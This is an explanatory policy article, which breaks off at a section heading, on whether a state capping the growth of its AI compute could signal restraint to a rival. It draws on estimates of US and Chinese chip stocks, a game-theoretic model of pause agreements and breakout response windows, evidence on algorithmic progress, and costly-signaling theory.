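# Capping the growth of national AI compute as a signal of restraint

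## What does it mean to cap the growth of a country's AI compute?

AI compute is the specialised chips, data centers and electricity that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. A cap on its growth is a commitment by a state that its national AI compute, or an input to it such as chip purchases or power for data centers, will expand no faster than a stated rate. A state could slow this growth for domestic reasons, such as a strained power grid, or to persuade a rival that it is not seeking lasting superiority over everyone else. Whether the diplomatic signal would work depends on what outsiders could observe, how much the slowdown would hurt a country with a commercial AI industry, and whether a suspicious rival would believe it.

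### From chips and electricity to models and services

An AI chip performs simple arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions, on very many numbers at once. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' stated specifications, and their real performance can differ.

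A data center lets thousands of these chips work together. Its operator mounts them in servers, links the servers with fast cables so they can share one calculation, and supplies electricity and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that the whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

The chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. In training, they run enormous quantities of text, images or other data through a model, compare its predictions with the real data, and slightly adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months. In inference, the chips run the finished model, whose internal numbers are now fixed, to answer users' questions piece by piece. Companies sell this service by subscription or by volume. Economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI agreements between rival countries, divides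 a lab's compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. These uses share the same chips, so compute used for one is not available for the others.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity, enough to power roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) converts that capacity to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving around a billion users and doing research and training. A year earlier, research and training took the larger share.

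A shift like OpenAI's changes the *use* of compute, which is separate from the *stock*, the amount a country has at a given moment. A growth cap limits the *rate* at which that stock grows.

Compute has become the usual measure of national AI strength mainly because data and algorithms, which also matter, are hard to count. People can copy them in seconds and hide them easily. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that gives the views of its scientists and not of the United Nations, lists five properties that set compute apart. Advanced AI requires it, and the amount used to train leading models has doubled about every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are physical and bulky, so they can be detected. Owners can deny others access to them. Engineers can measure their computing power in operations per second. The supply is also concentrated,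 with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

The measure has limits. Researchers use the term algorithmic progress for better methods that get more capability from the same compute. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital trends, cites the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, which cut training costs substantially through optimised techniques. The chapter also warns that national figures are scarce, because companies treat the details as trade secrets and governments treat them as strategic.

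### How much compute the United States and China have

The best public estimates come from customs records and company accounts. *Geopolitics of AI* (Epoch AI, updated 27 October 2026) estimates that 72% of the AI compute that chipmakers have supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share has been rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimates, puts it at 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026. According to the report, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but a smaller share of compute because it relies on weaker chips.

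These shares have wide margins of error. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Epoch AI also notes in its work on smuggling that US export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips located abroad. The low share of world compute inside China therefore doesn't show how much compute Chinese firms can use.

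When measuring growth, it matters whether a figure describes the total stock of compute or the additions to it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) puts cumulative world sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running. The stock tripled during 2025, so that year's additions were twice the starting stock and made up about two-thirds of the world's AI compute at the end of the year.

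Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (29 October 2026) that, by Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the chips companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. A separate estimate of 18 November 2026, on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, is that total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. The two figures are close because, if sales keep growing by a steady factor, total capacity eventually grows by the same factor. These are world rates, but the United States takes most of the new chips, so its own rate cannot be far from them.

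### A growth cap in numbers

Suppose a country has 10 million H100-equivalents and is on course to have 30 million in a year and 90 million in two. Its government promises that the stock will grow by no more than 50% a year, which limits it to 15 million after one year and 22.5 million after two. The growth that would have happened without the cap is the *baseline*, and the promise restrains the country only because 50% is below it. If a chip shortage would have held the country to 12 million anyway, it would give up nothing by making the same promise. Such a shortage is plausible. The Washington think tank CNAS, in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), judged that chip production had become a binding constraint on the build-out.

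Suppose the government instead makes a stock declaration, announcing that it has 10 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors could confirm the exact number, but it would be equally true whether the country planned to have 10 million or 30 million a year later.

A limit on the size of single training runs need not slow the growth of a country's total compute. If the rule capped each run at 100,000 H100-equivalents, the country could fill its data centers with 100 runs of that size today and 300 after a year of tripling, without breaking the rule.

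In a pause in model development, companies stop work on stronger models while construction continues. The country still reaches 30 million chips on schedule, and the chips serve customers or safety research in the meantime. Gan assumes in his model that installed compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does, so a lab that paused for a year would restart with four times the compute it had when it stopped. This fourfold annual growth is faster than the tripling that Epoch AI measured for 2025. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of when AI labs should slow down, the lab would then pass later milestones faster than if it had worked at full speed without a pause. The study also cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that compute left unused under an international agreement could produce a very fast jump in capability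 once the agreement ended.

The growth cap, by contrast, limits the country to 15 million H100-equivalents but lets companies use all of them to train the most powerful model they can. A government that wanted to limit both its country's total compute and the training of powerful models would need two commitments.

Export controls could bring the country to the same 15 million without any promise. If foreign suppliers refused to sell it more, an outside observer would count as many chips as under the cap but could infer nothing from the number about the country's intentions, because its government did not choose it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues for tighter limits on chipmaking equipment to halt China's domestic expansion of AI chip production. Existing controls already limit China's supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, to produce less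 than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### Why a commercial build-out can alarm a rival

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named the *security dilemma*, a trap that states can fall into without any of them wanting a conflict. One state arms itself for safety. Its neighbours cannot be sure that safety is the motive, so they arm too, and the first state feels less safe than when it began. Gan describes the same mechanism in AI, where each government hesitates to restrain its own industry for fear of falling behind a rival that does not slow down. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks the conditions for this dilemma already exist, since major powers increasingly regard the most advanced AI as a national security priority.

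Rivals' most extreme fear is that one state will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the phrase into debates about AI with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Military leads have seldom been that large, partly because competitors have usually had years to respond. The worry about AI rests on feedback, because once models can do AI research, a better model shortens the search for the next one. In Gan's calibration, which describes a scenario and not a forecast, going from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months, and the second half of that progress takes only about three months. A government that expects progress to accelerate like this has reason to worry about a lead that would look modest in most industries.

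A *confidence-building measure* is a step that lowers mistrust between states without necessarily limiting their forces. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, Cold War adversaries agreed to announce their largest military manoeuvres three weeks ahead. They could still hold the manoeuvres, but a neighbour was less likely to mistake an exercise for the start of an invasion. Declaring compute stocks would also be a confidence-building measure. A growth cap goes further, because the state forgoes chips it would otherwise have had. This makes it closer to arms control, although a state could adopt a cap alone, without a treaty.

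In the United States, a cap would mostly slow building by private companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of this compute has little to do with a race for the strongest model. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see, and Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Customers are also paying for the expansion. The annualised revenue of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

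The same expansion can look different from Beijing. Chips that answer customers' questions this month can train a new model next month, so a commercial motive for buying them doesn't guarantee how they will be used later. The spending is also on a scale that people associate with national projects. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US economic output. American policy writers also openly describe the build-out as a contest. *The Compute Coalition* (Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead". IFP recommends export restrictions as a way to "maximize the United States' AI compute advantage". A Chinese official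 who read these texts beside the figure of 78% could reasonably conclude that the United States was trying to build a lead that China could never close, even if the private firms buying the chips had no such aim.

### Where things stand

There is no public record of a government offering to cap the growth of its own AI compute to reassure a rival. The closest real limits are in Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore, which, according to the World Bank, have all temporarily paused construction of new data centers to reduce the strain on their power grids.

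The proposal closest in name is a 2023 paper by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, which called for a treaty with a "global compute cap", though this cap would limit the compute used to train a model, not the expansion of any country's data centers. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China declare their compute, admit inspectors and pause the development of stronger models for five years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written essays that favour pacing frontier AI and treat the danger of losing ground to a foreign program as a central difficulty.

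## Why would a rival care how fast compute grows, and not only how much there is?

Construction of new compute continues during a pause in model development, so two rivals that agreed to pause could each train a stronger model faster with every month that passed. A rival deciding whether to trust a pause has to plan for how fast the other country could race with the compute it has today, and for how fast it could race in two years, which depends on how quickly its compute grows.

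### From compute to research speed

Gan measures progress through the 18-month stretch described earlier, from automated machine-learning engineering to superhuman science, on a capability index from 0 to 1. The 18 months is the time a lab needs at full speed, and Gan took it from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of proposals for domestic regulation. A lab's speed along the index depends on how much its best current model helps with research and on its *research capacity*, which he calibrates as the square root of the compute it uses for research. Quadrupling the compute therefore only doubles the capacity. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so research capacity doubles every twelve.

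Under these assumptions, Gan's equations can be used to compare the effects of a lab's starting compute and its growth rate, though his paper does not make this comparison. A lab that started with half the compute, growing at the same rate, would need 22.1 months instead of 18. A lab that started with the full amount, but whose compute doubled every twelve months instead of every six, would need 22.5 months. Over a race of a year and a half, then, halving the growth rate delays a lab about as much as halving its starting compute. Over a longer race the growth rate matters more, because the gap between a fast-growing and a slow-growing stock keeps widening.

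### The window shrinks while nothing visible changes

In Gan's main example, a follower is six months behind a leader. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, and its own research is slow, so it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

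Suppose both countries now agree to pause for 36 months. They stop capability research and stop adopting each other's advances but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. Then the follower secretly resumes work at full speed. Such a secret or sudden move is called a *breakout*, and the time the leader has to respond is the *response window*. Gan measures the window from the start of the secret program until the follower reaches the leader's frozen frontier, minus any time the leader needs to restart. His main example sets the restart time to zero.

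A breakout on the first day of the pause would give the leader a 12-month window. After a year of honest compliance, the same breakout would give it 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The follower starts from the same model and has the same distance to cover each time, but its data centers have kept adding chips. By month 24 its compute has grown sixteenfold and its research capacity fourfold. The window shrinks by a smaller factor because much of the follower's catching up comes from diffusion, which does not depend on its chips.

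An observer who compared only the two countries' best models would see no change for two years. Inspectors who kept to a fixed standard would also become too slow to catch a breakout in time. Gan gives the example of an alarm that sounds ten months after a breakout begins. That would be soon enough for a breakout on the first day of the pause, but a follower that broke out in month 12 would overtake the leader before the alarm sounded.

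### When the window becomes too short

If the window for responding to a breakout becomes too short, inspections good enough to deter one cost more than the pause is worth, and the agreement ends. Gan models this as a game between the two governments. Each receives 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other fails to respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other races ahead. These payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of strategic control, the cost of development and the chance of a catastrophe.

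A government's payoff is 1.5 higher than in an open race if it keeps the pause, and 2.2 higher if it gets away with a breakout. If inspectors catch the breakout in time, the other side restarts and both get the payoff of an open race. A government will therefore break out if its chance of not being caught in time is above 68% (1.5 divided by 2.2). To deter it, inspectors have to catch a breakout in time at least 32% of the time.

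In the model, inspectors discover a breakout at random, at a monthly rate that depends on how much the two governments spend on monitoring. Neither government will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. At the price Gan assumes, that buys an average of one discovery every 18 months, so the chance of catching a breakout takes 6.9 months to reach 32%. Gan calls these 6.9 months the *critical window*. If the window were shorter, the governments could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would cost them more than the pause is worth.

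The follower's window falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause. Gan supposes that the governments meet at review dates to decide whether to continue, and month 18.9 is the last review at which both would agree to do so. This date depends most on how fast compute grows and on the cost of monitoring. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the last such review comes in month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement from starting. If the two countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and verify it, the pause becomes more valuable to both and lasts until month 25.5.

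Rivals of similar strength have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the assumed monitoring cost.

### Adding a growth cap to the pause

Gan considers different growth rates for compute, but keeps each rate the same before and during the pause. A cap would change the rate only once the pause had begun. The example below extends his equation 18 to that case. The extension and its results are not in his paper.

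Equation 18 covers two equally capable countries. A breakout puts one of them ahead at once, so the follower's catch-up time is no longer meaningful. Gan instead asks how long a secret program would take to make as much progress as a full-speed lab makes in its first *D* months, where *D* is the lead that would be decisive. He applies the same formula to a secret advance by the leader, which is the case a Chinese official would consider when judging an American cap, since the United States would be ahead.

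Suppose a lab's research capacity starts at 1, and we count its progress in months of work at that capacity. At full speed, capacity grows at a rate *g*, so the lab does (e^(gD) − 1)/g months of work in *D* months. If the decisive lead is 12 months and capacity doubles in that time (g = ln2/12), the lab does in 12 months what would take it 17.3 months without adding chips.

During the pause nobody uses this capacity to build stronger models, but it keeps growing, now at a rate *h*. By month *d* of the pause it has reached e^(hd). A breakout that begins then does e^(hd)(e^(hw) − 1)/h of work in its first *w* months. It becomes decisive when this total equals the earlier one. Solving for *w* gives the response window:

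w = (1/h) × ln(1 + (h/g)(e^(gD) − 1)e^(−hd))

If *h* equals *g*, this is Gan's equation 18. The help that researchers get from better models cancels out of the formula, because both programs start from the same model and make the same total progress. The table gives the window in months for a decisive lead of 12 months.

| Month of the pause when the breakout begins | Compute doubles every 6 months | Compute doubles every 12 months | Compute frozen |
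|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 17.3 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 17.3 |
| 24 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 17.3 |
| 36 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 17.3 |
| Last supportable review | month 12.4 | month 28.4 | none; the window stays open |

Halving the growth rate moves the last supportable review from month 12.4 to month 28.4, with the same inspectors and payoffs. If compute stops growing, the window does not shrink.

The benefit of a growth cap comes late. On the first day, halving the growth rate lengthens the window by only two months. Gan finds something similar for the follower in his main example, where halving the growth of its research capacity alone lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. Halving growth has the smaller effect because a year gives a difference in growth rates little time to compound, and the follower gets most of its early progress from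 copying. A rival's growth cap therefore does little for a government that fears a breakout next month and much more for one worried about the third year of a long pause.

The formula also assumes that a country that breaks out still keeps to the cap while it secretly trains. If it instead returned to its old growth rate on the day of the breakout, the window at month 24 would be 7.0 months instead of 7.7, and the last supportable review would come in month 24.8 instead of 28.4. Most of the benefit would remain, because it comes from the chips the country did not install in the previous two years. The benefit would shrink further if the country had quietly stockpiled chips.

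### How far to trust the numbers

The dates depend on several assumptions that could be wrong by a wide margin. In Gan's model, nothing that governments or companies do changes how fast compute grows. A real pause might slow this growth, if companies cancelled orders for chips they no longer needed for training, or it might speed it up. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that states expecting limits could stockpile compute before the limits arrive.

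The assumed growth rate is also high. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year before and during the pause, the rate Epoch AI measures for the world, the last supportable review under equation 18 would come about four months later than month 12.4. The pause would have more time even without a cap, and a cap would have less growth to remove.

The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. Modest changes to the payoffs greatly affect the results. If the leader would end up with 55% of the control after an open race instead of half, the follower has more reason to break out, and the date in his main example falls from month 18.9 to 10.8. When he replaces the payoffs' mild risks with those his own scenario implies, a race at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather wait than restart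 in response to a breakout, so its threat to do so is not credible and no inspection can deter the follower. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can run from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Gan also counts a country as defeated when a rival overtakes its frozen frontier. In his main example, the follower overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months, but the leader still reaches the end of the index first, in month 39.6. If only reaching the end first mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive.

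These results all concern a cap combined with a pause. A cap alone would slow the race, as in the earlier comparison of 18 months with 22.5, but it would not freeze the gap between the rivals or give either of them a stable period in which to respond.

### Better algorithms can stand in for more chips

Gan's calculation also assumes that the speed of the race depends almost entirely on compute. The most obvious challenge to this assumption is algorithmic progress, which researchers measure by how much less compute a lab needs each year to reach the same level of capability. If that requirement falls tenfold in a year, a country that adds no chips can end the year training a model that would have needed ten times its compute at the start. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. He warns that controls on compute will stop working if it goes far enough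 for a single consumer graphics card to train a dangerous model.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress differ by more than a factor of ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates a 2- to 6-fold gain in efficiency a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates into a baseline of about 2.5-fold and focuses mainly on the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale and estimates about 9-fold a year for models with the most efficient algorithms, with a range from 3 to 40. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute, which shows how quickly followers can match leaders.

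Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The essay explains that the evidence is weak because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, benchmarks go out of date within a few years, and researchers often fit a trend to a handful of models. Even for pre-training, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, published figures range from 1.1 to 300 times a year.

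Nearly all of these central estimates equal or exceed the 2.6-fold annual growth of the chip fleet. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts better algorithms as equivalent to more chips. It multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms into a single growth rate for "effective compute", which it conservatively puts at tenfold a year. A growth cap limits the gains from hardware and investment but not those from algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the chip fleet grows 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 7.8-fold. If a cap doubled the time the fleet takes to double, effective compute would still grow 4.8-fold a year.

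The same reasoning applies to the pause. Gan assumes that algorithms stop improving because both countries have stopped capability research. But if university researchers and firms elsewhere keep publishing, and efficiency keeps tripling every year with the same effect as extra chips, the last supportable review in the worked example comes in month 5.2 without a cap and month 8.7 with one. Freezing the chips entirely would delay it only to month 16.6. A growth cap therefore needs to be combined with some restraint on research for the pause to last. Barnett likewise thinks that governments would probably need to restrict AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months.

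### Algorithmic progress may need compute too

The strongest reply is that much algorithmic progress happens because compute is growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports this by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017, at different amounts of training compute. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM with about 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as many. A lab with more compute therefore gains more from the same algorithm.

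An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient over ten years, compared with the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the steady advance of chip hardware, would have brought. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that at 10^16 operations the algorithmic gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware. Most of the remaining gain appears only at large scale. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. A later rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training data accounts for most of the remainder. If this is right, a lab whose compute stopped growing would also make much less algorithmic progress.

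Finding new algorithms also takes compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a method that saves half the compute in a small experiment might save 99.9% in a very large one, so researchers have to test such methods at many scales to learn how much they save. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) examines a selection of well-known algorithms and concludes that some help regardless of compute, but that the most important ones tend to depend on it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the compute spent on experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress, so in its forecast, slower growth in compute also slows growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

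Slower compute growth would probably slow algorithmic progress too, but the evidence is not conclusive, and nobody can yet say by how much. The experiments behind the scale argument stopped at 10^18 operations, so its conclusion about frontier models is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's essay attributes much of the measured progress to better training data, and notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute. The forecast makes its assumption partly to simplify the mathematics, and that assumption rules out from the start any takeoff driven by software alone.

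Algorithms also create less of a gap between rivals than chips do, because a method that one country publishes or leaks will work on the other's machines, while a data center stays where it is. This is why diffusion plays such a large part in Gan's model. Shared algorithmic progress makes both countries' chips more productive and leaves the ratio between them much as it was. A cap on a rival's chips can therefore still reassure a government that fears permanent inferiority. It is less reassuring to one that fears a sudden breakout, because the same progress shortens the time anyone would need to build a dangerous model.

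### Chips that already exist

A cap on growth also leaves a country's existing compute in place, and companies can move chips from serving customers to research. According to the registration statement for Anthropic's share offering, cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), at most 38% of the company's compute spending went to serving paying customers in 2025, and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal work and free users.

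Gan's full-speed lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If a country breaking out gave the customers' share to research as well, its research compute would rise overnight to 1.9 times its previous level. In the worked example, the last supportable review would move from month 28.4 to month 17.3 with the cap, and from month 12.4 to month 6.8 without it. This is a serious loss, but a country can take chips from customers only once. The extra compute equals about five and a half months of growth at Gan's assumed rate, while uncapped growth continues every month. A company that already spends most of its compute on research has less to shift. If all the compute that Anthropic did not sell in early 2026 had gone to research, cutting off every paying customer would have increased its research compute by only about 37%.

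Some kinds of pause would leave more compute that could be switched back to training. One option in the AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies to use all their compute to serve customers during the pause. This would make the pause easier to enforce, but companies could then suddenly switch every chip back to training.

Companies could also build much larger models with their present research compute. Epoch AI found that the final training run, which produces the released model, takes only a small fraction of what developers spend on research compute. For MiniMax, a Chinese developer, the median estimate is 12.2% excluding its Hailuo models, similar to OpenAI's share. A run that uses an eighth of the budget can grow eightfold before the lab needs another chip. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that labs might keep enlarging their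 training runs about fivefold a year even if their total compute grew more slowly. At that pace, it would take more than a year for a cap to limit the largest runs. The lab would have less compute left for experiments, which the evidence above suggests are the source of better algorithms.

The largest reserve of compute lies outside the leading labs. Epoch AI's world estimates imply that the United States had about 9 to 12 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, while OpenAI used less than a million for research and training. If the US government took control of all American chips, it could run a research program with more than ten times OpenAI's compute. In the worked example, a breakout with ten times the usual compute would take 4.8 months to become decisive if it began on the first day of the pause, and 5.5 months if the stock were then frozen for good. Both are shorter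 than the critical window of 6.9 months. A rival that took this possibility seriously would consider no growth cap sufficient and would want limits on the stock or on its use.

Such a seizure would be hard to carry out. The government would have to take chips from Meta's feeds, Google's cloud customers and thousands of smaller firms, and then connect machines built for other purposes. Anthropic's registration statement warns investors that the company's infrastructure could suit it poorly if its needs change. The tenfold figure is therefore an upper bound for an emergency, and a secret program could use far less.

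### When AI does the research

Gan's model already accounts for AI that helps with AI research. With the same compute, research runs ten times as fast at the end of his index as at the beginning. A more radical possibility is that AI systems could improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates on the chips a country already has.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the condition under which progress in AI software speeds itself up. The growth rate of software quality, *A*, is proportional to A^(λ − β), where λ reflects how strongly better software speeds up research and β reflects how much harder each improvement makes the next one to find. If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, progress slows unless something else, such as more chips, sustains it.

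Researchers usually estimate this balance by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort, and a result above 1 points towards acceleration. According to Epoch AI's essay, published estimates fall on both sides of 1. The baseline figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* are 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for research inputs. These give a ratio of about 1.07, which is so close to 1 that it shows little either way, given how uncertain the data are.

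Barnett sees a particular danger in models that can automate AI research. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it afterwards, so a country could make rapid progress without another large training run. Companies are already moving in this direction. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at OpenAI's customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's registration statement as making AI that improves AI its core business plan.

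A country with twice the compute can run about twice as many automated researchers, so capping compute growth would also slow growth in their number. That number could still grow faster than compute, because each chip can run more agents as hardware and software improve. Epoch AI estimates that in one year the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its compute capacity, counted in the usual way, grew 2.6-fold.

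Automated researchers would also have to test their ideas. If the benefits of the most valuable algorithms appear only in very large experiments, a million automated researchers would be waiting for the same few clusters, and the growth of those clusters would set the pace of research. Epoch AI's essay describes this argument as suggestive but the evidence for it as shaky, and says automated researchers might find ways around the bottleneck. A rival's view of a growth cap depends heavily on whether experiments or ideas are the bottleneck. If experiments are, a cap would slow the whole takeoff, but if ideas are, a country could complete the takeoff with the chips it had when it made the promise.

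## When would a slowdown convince a rival of restraint?

A government could cap the growth of its AI compute to change what a rival believes about its aims, whether or not the cap would hold back a takeoff in AI. The rival cannot observe those aims, and a state that wanted dominance would have a strong reason to look harmless until it was ready. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and their common answer is that an action informs an observer when a dishonest actor would lose more by taking it than an honest one would.

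### The theory of costly signals

Michael Spence set out the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) with the example of schooling. Some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. Schooling doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers a half. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will skip schooling if 2 − *y* is less than 1, which happens when *y* is above 1. The more productive workers will get *y* units if 2 − *y*/2 is more than 1, which happens when *y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore lets employers tell the two groups apart.

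In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished *signals*, whose meaning rests on convention and which a liar can send as easily as anyone, from *indices*, which observers trust because they seem tied to what a state can do or wants to do. By his standard, a speech promising restraint is a signal, and an empty site where a company would otherwise have built a data center is closer to an index.

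In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for a leader to make a signal costly. *Sinking costs* means accepting a loss now, whatever happens later. *Tying hands* means arranging to suffer later only if one breaks one's word, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish a leader for abandoning. Most real actions mix the two. Mobilising troops costs money immediately, and it also makes a state more willing to fight because the state is now more likely to win.

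Fearon was mainly concerned with threats. Andrew Kydd applied the theory to reassurance, where a state wants others to believe that it will not exploit them. In his model, a gesture builds trust if it is large enough that an untrustworthy state would not risk making it, but small enough that a trustworthy state would. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of the effects Kydd predicted.

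### Four ways of paying

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) observed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the state pays and in whether its later conduct changes the amount. Combining these differences gives four mechanisms, two of them new. The state pays *installment costs* in the future whatever it does, such as the cost of maintaining a nuclear base abroad after building it. It pays *reducible costs* up front but recovers some of them if it keeps its word. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters pays for them now but suffers less if it carries out its threat to fight.

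Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that X's signal had cost 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Mechanism | When the state pays | Effect of later conduct on the cost | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
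|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | None | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | Later | None | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | Later | The state pays only if it breaks its word | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible costs | Now | The state recovers the cost if it keeps its word | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four types of cost, only reducible costs made a low-cost signal do better than a costless one. This fits Fearon's suspicion that a half-hearted gesture exposes a lack of resolve. Installment costs had the weakest effect, and the difference between 4.00 and 4.35 was not statistically significant. The participants judged threats between imaginary countries, so the ratings are a loose guide to how Chinese or American officials would judge a promise of restraint. But they suggest that a cap set just below expected growth might earn no credit.

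### From signaling theory to AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applies these mechanisms to AI. It gives public commitments to test AI models as an example of tied hands, licensing requirements for algorithms as a sunk cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. Its examples of installment costs include tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers. None of its examples is a limit on the number of chips.

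The study's closest parallel to a growth cap comes from a company. Anthropic held back its Claude model until another developer had released a similarly capable product, giving up future revenue. The study counts this as an installment cost that made the company's commitment to safety more credible. The case has a weakness as evidence, because outsiders could not know how much revenue Anthropic had given up or whether Claude would have been ready for sale sooner.

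According to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, governments and companies can send stronger signals together than apart, but companies may think differently about what counts as a cost. This matters for a cap because the government would make the promise while private firms would bear most of the cost. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage argues for more work on such signals because he expects that, without them, developers will cut more corners on safety for fear that rivals will exploit or outcompete them.

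### Does a state pay for a growth cap in installments?

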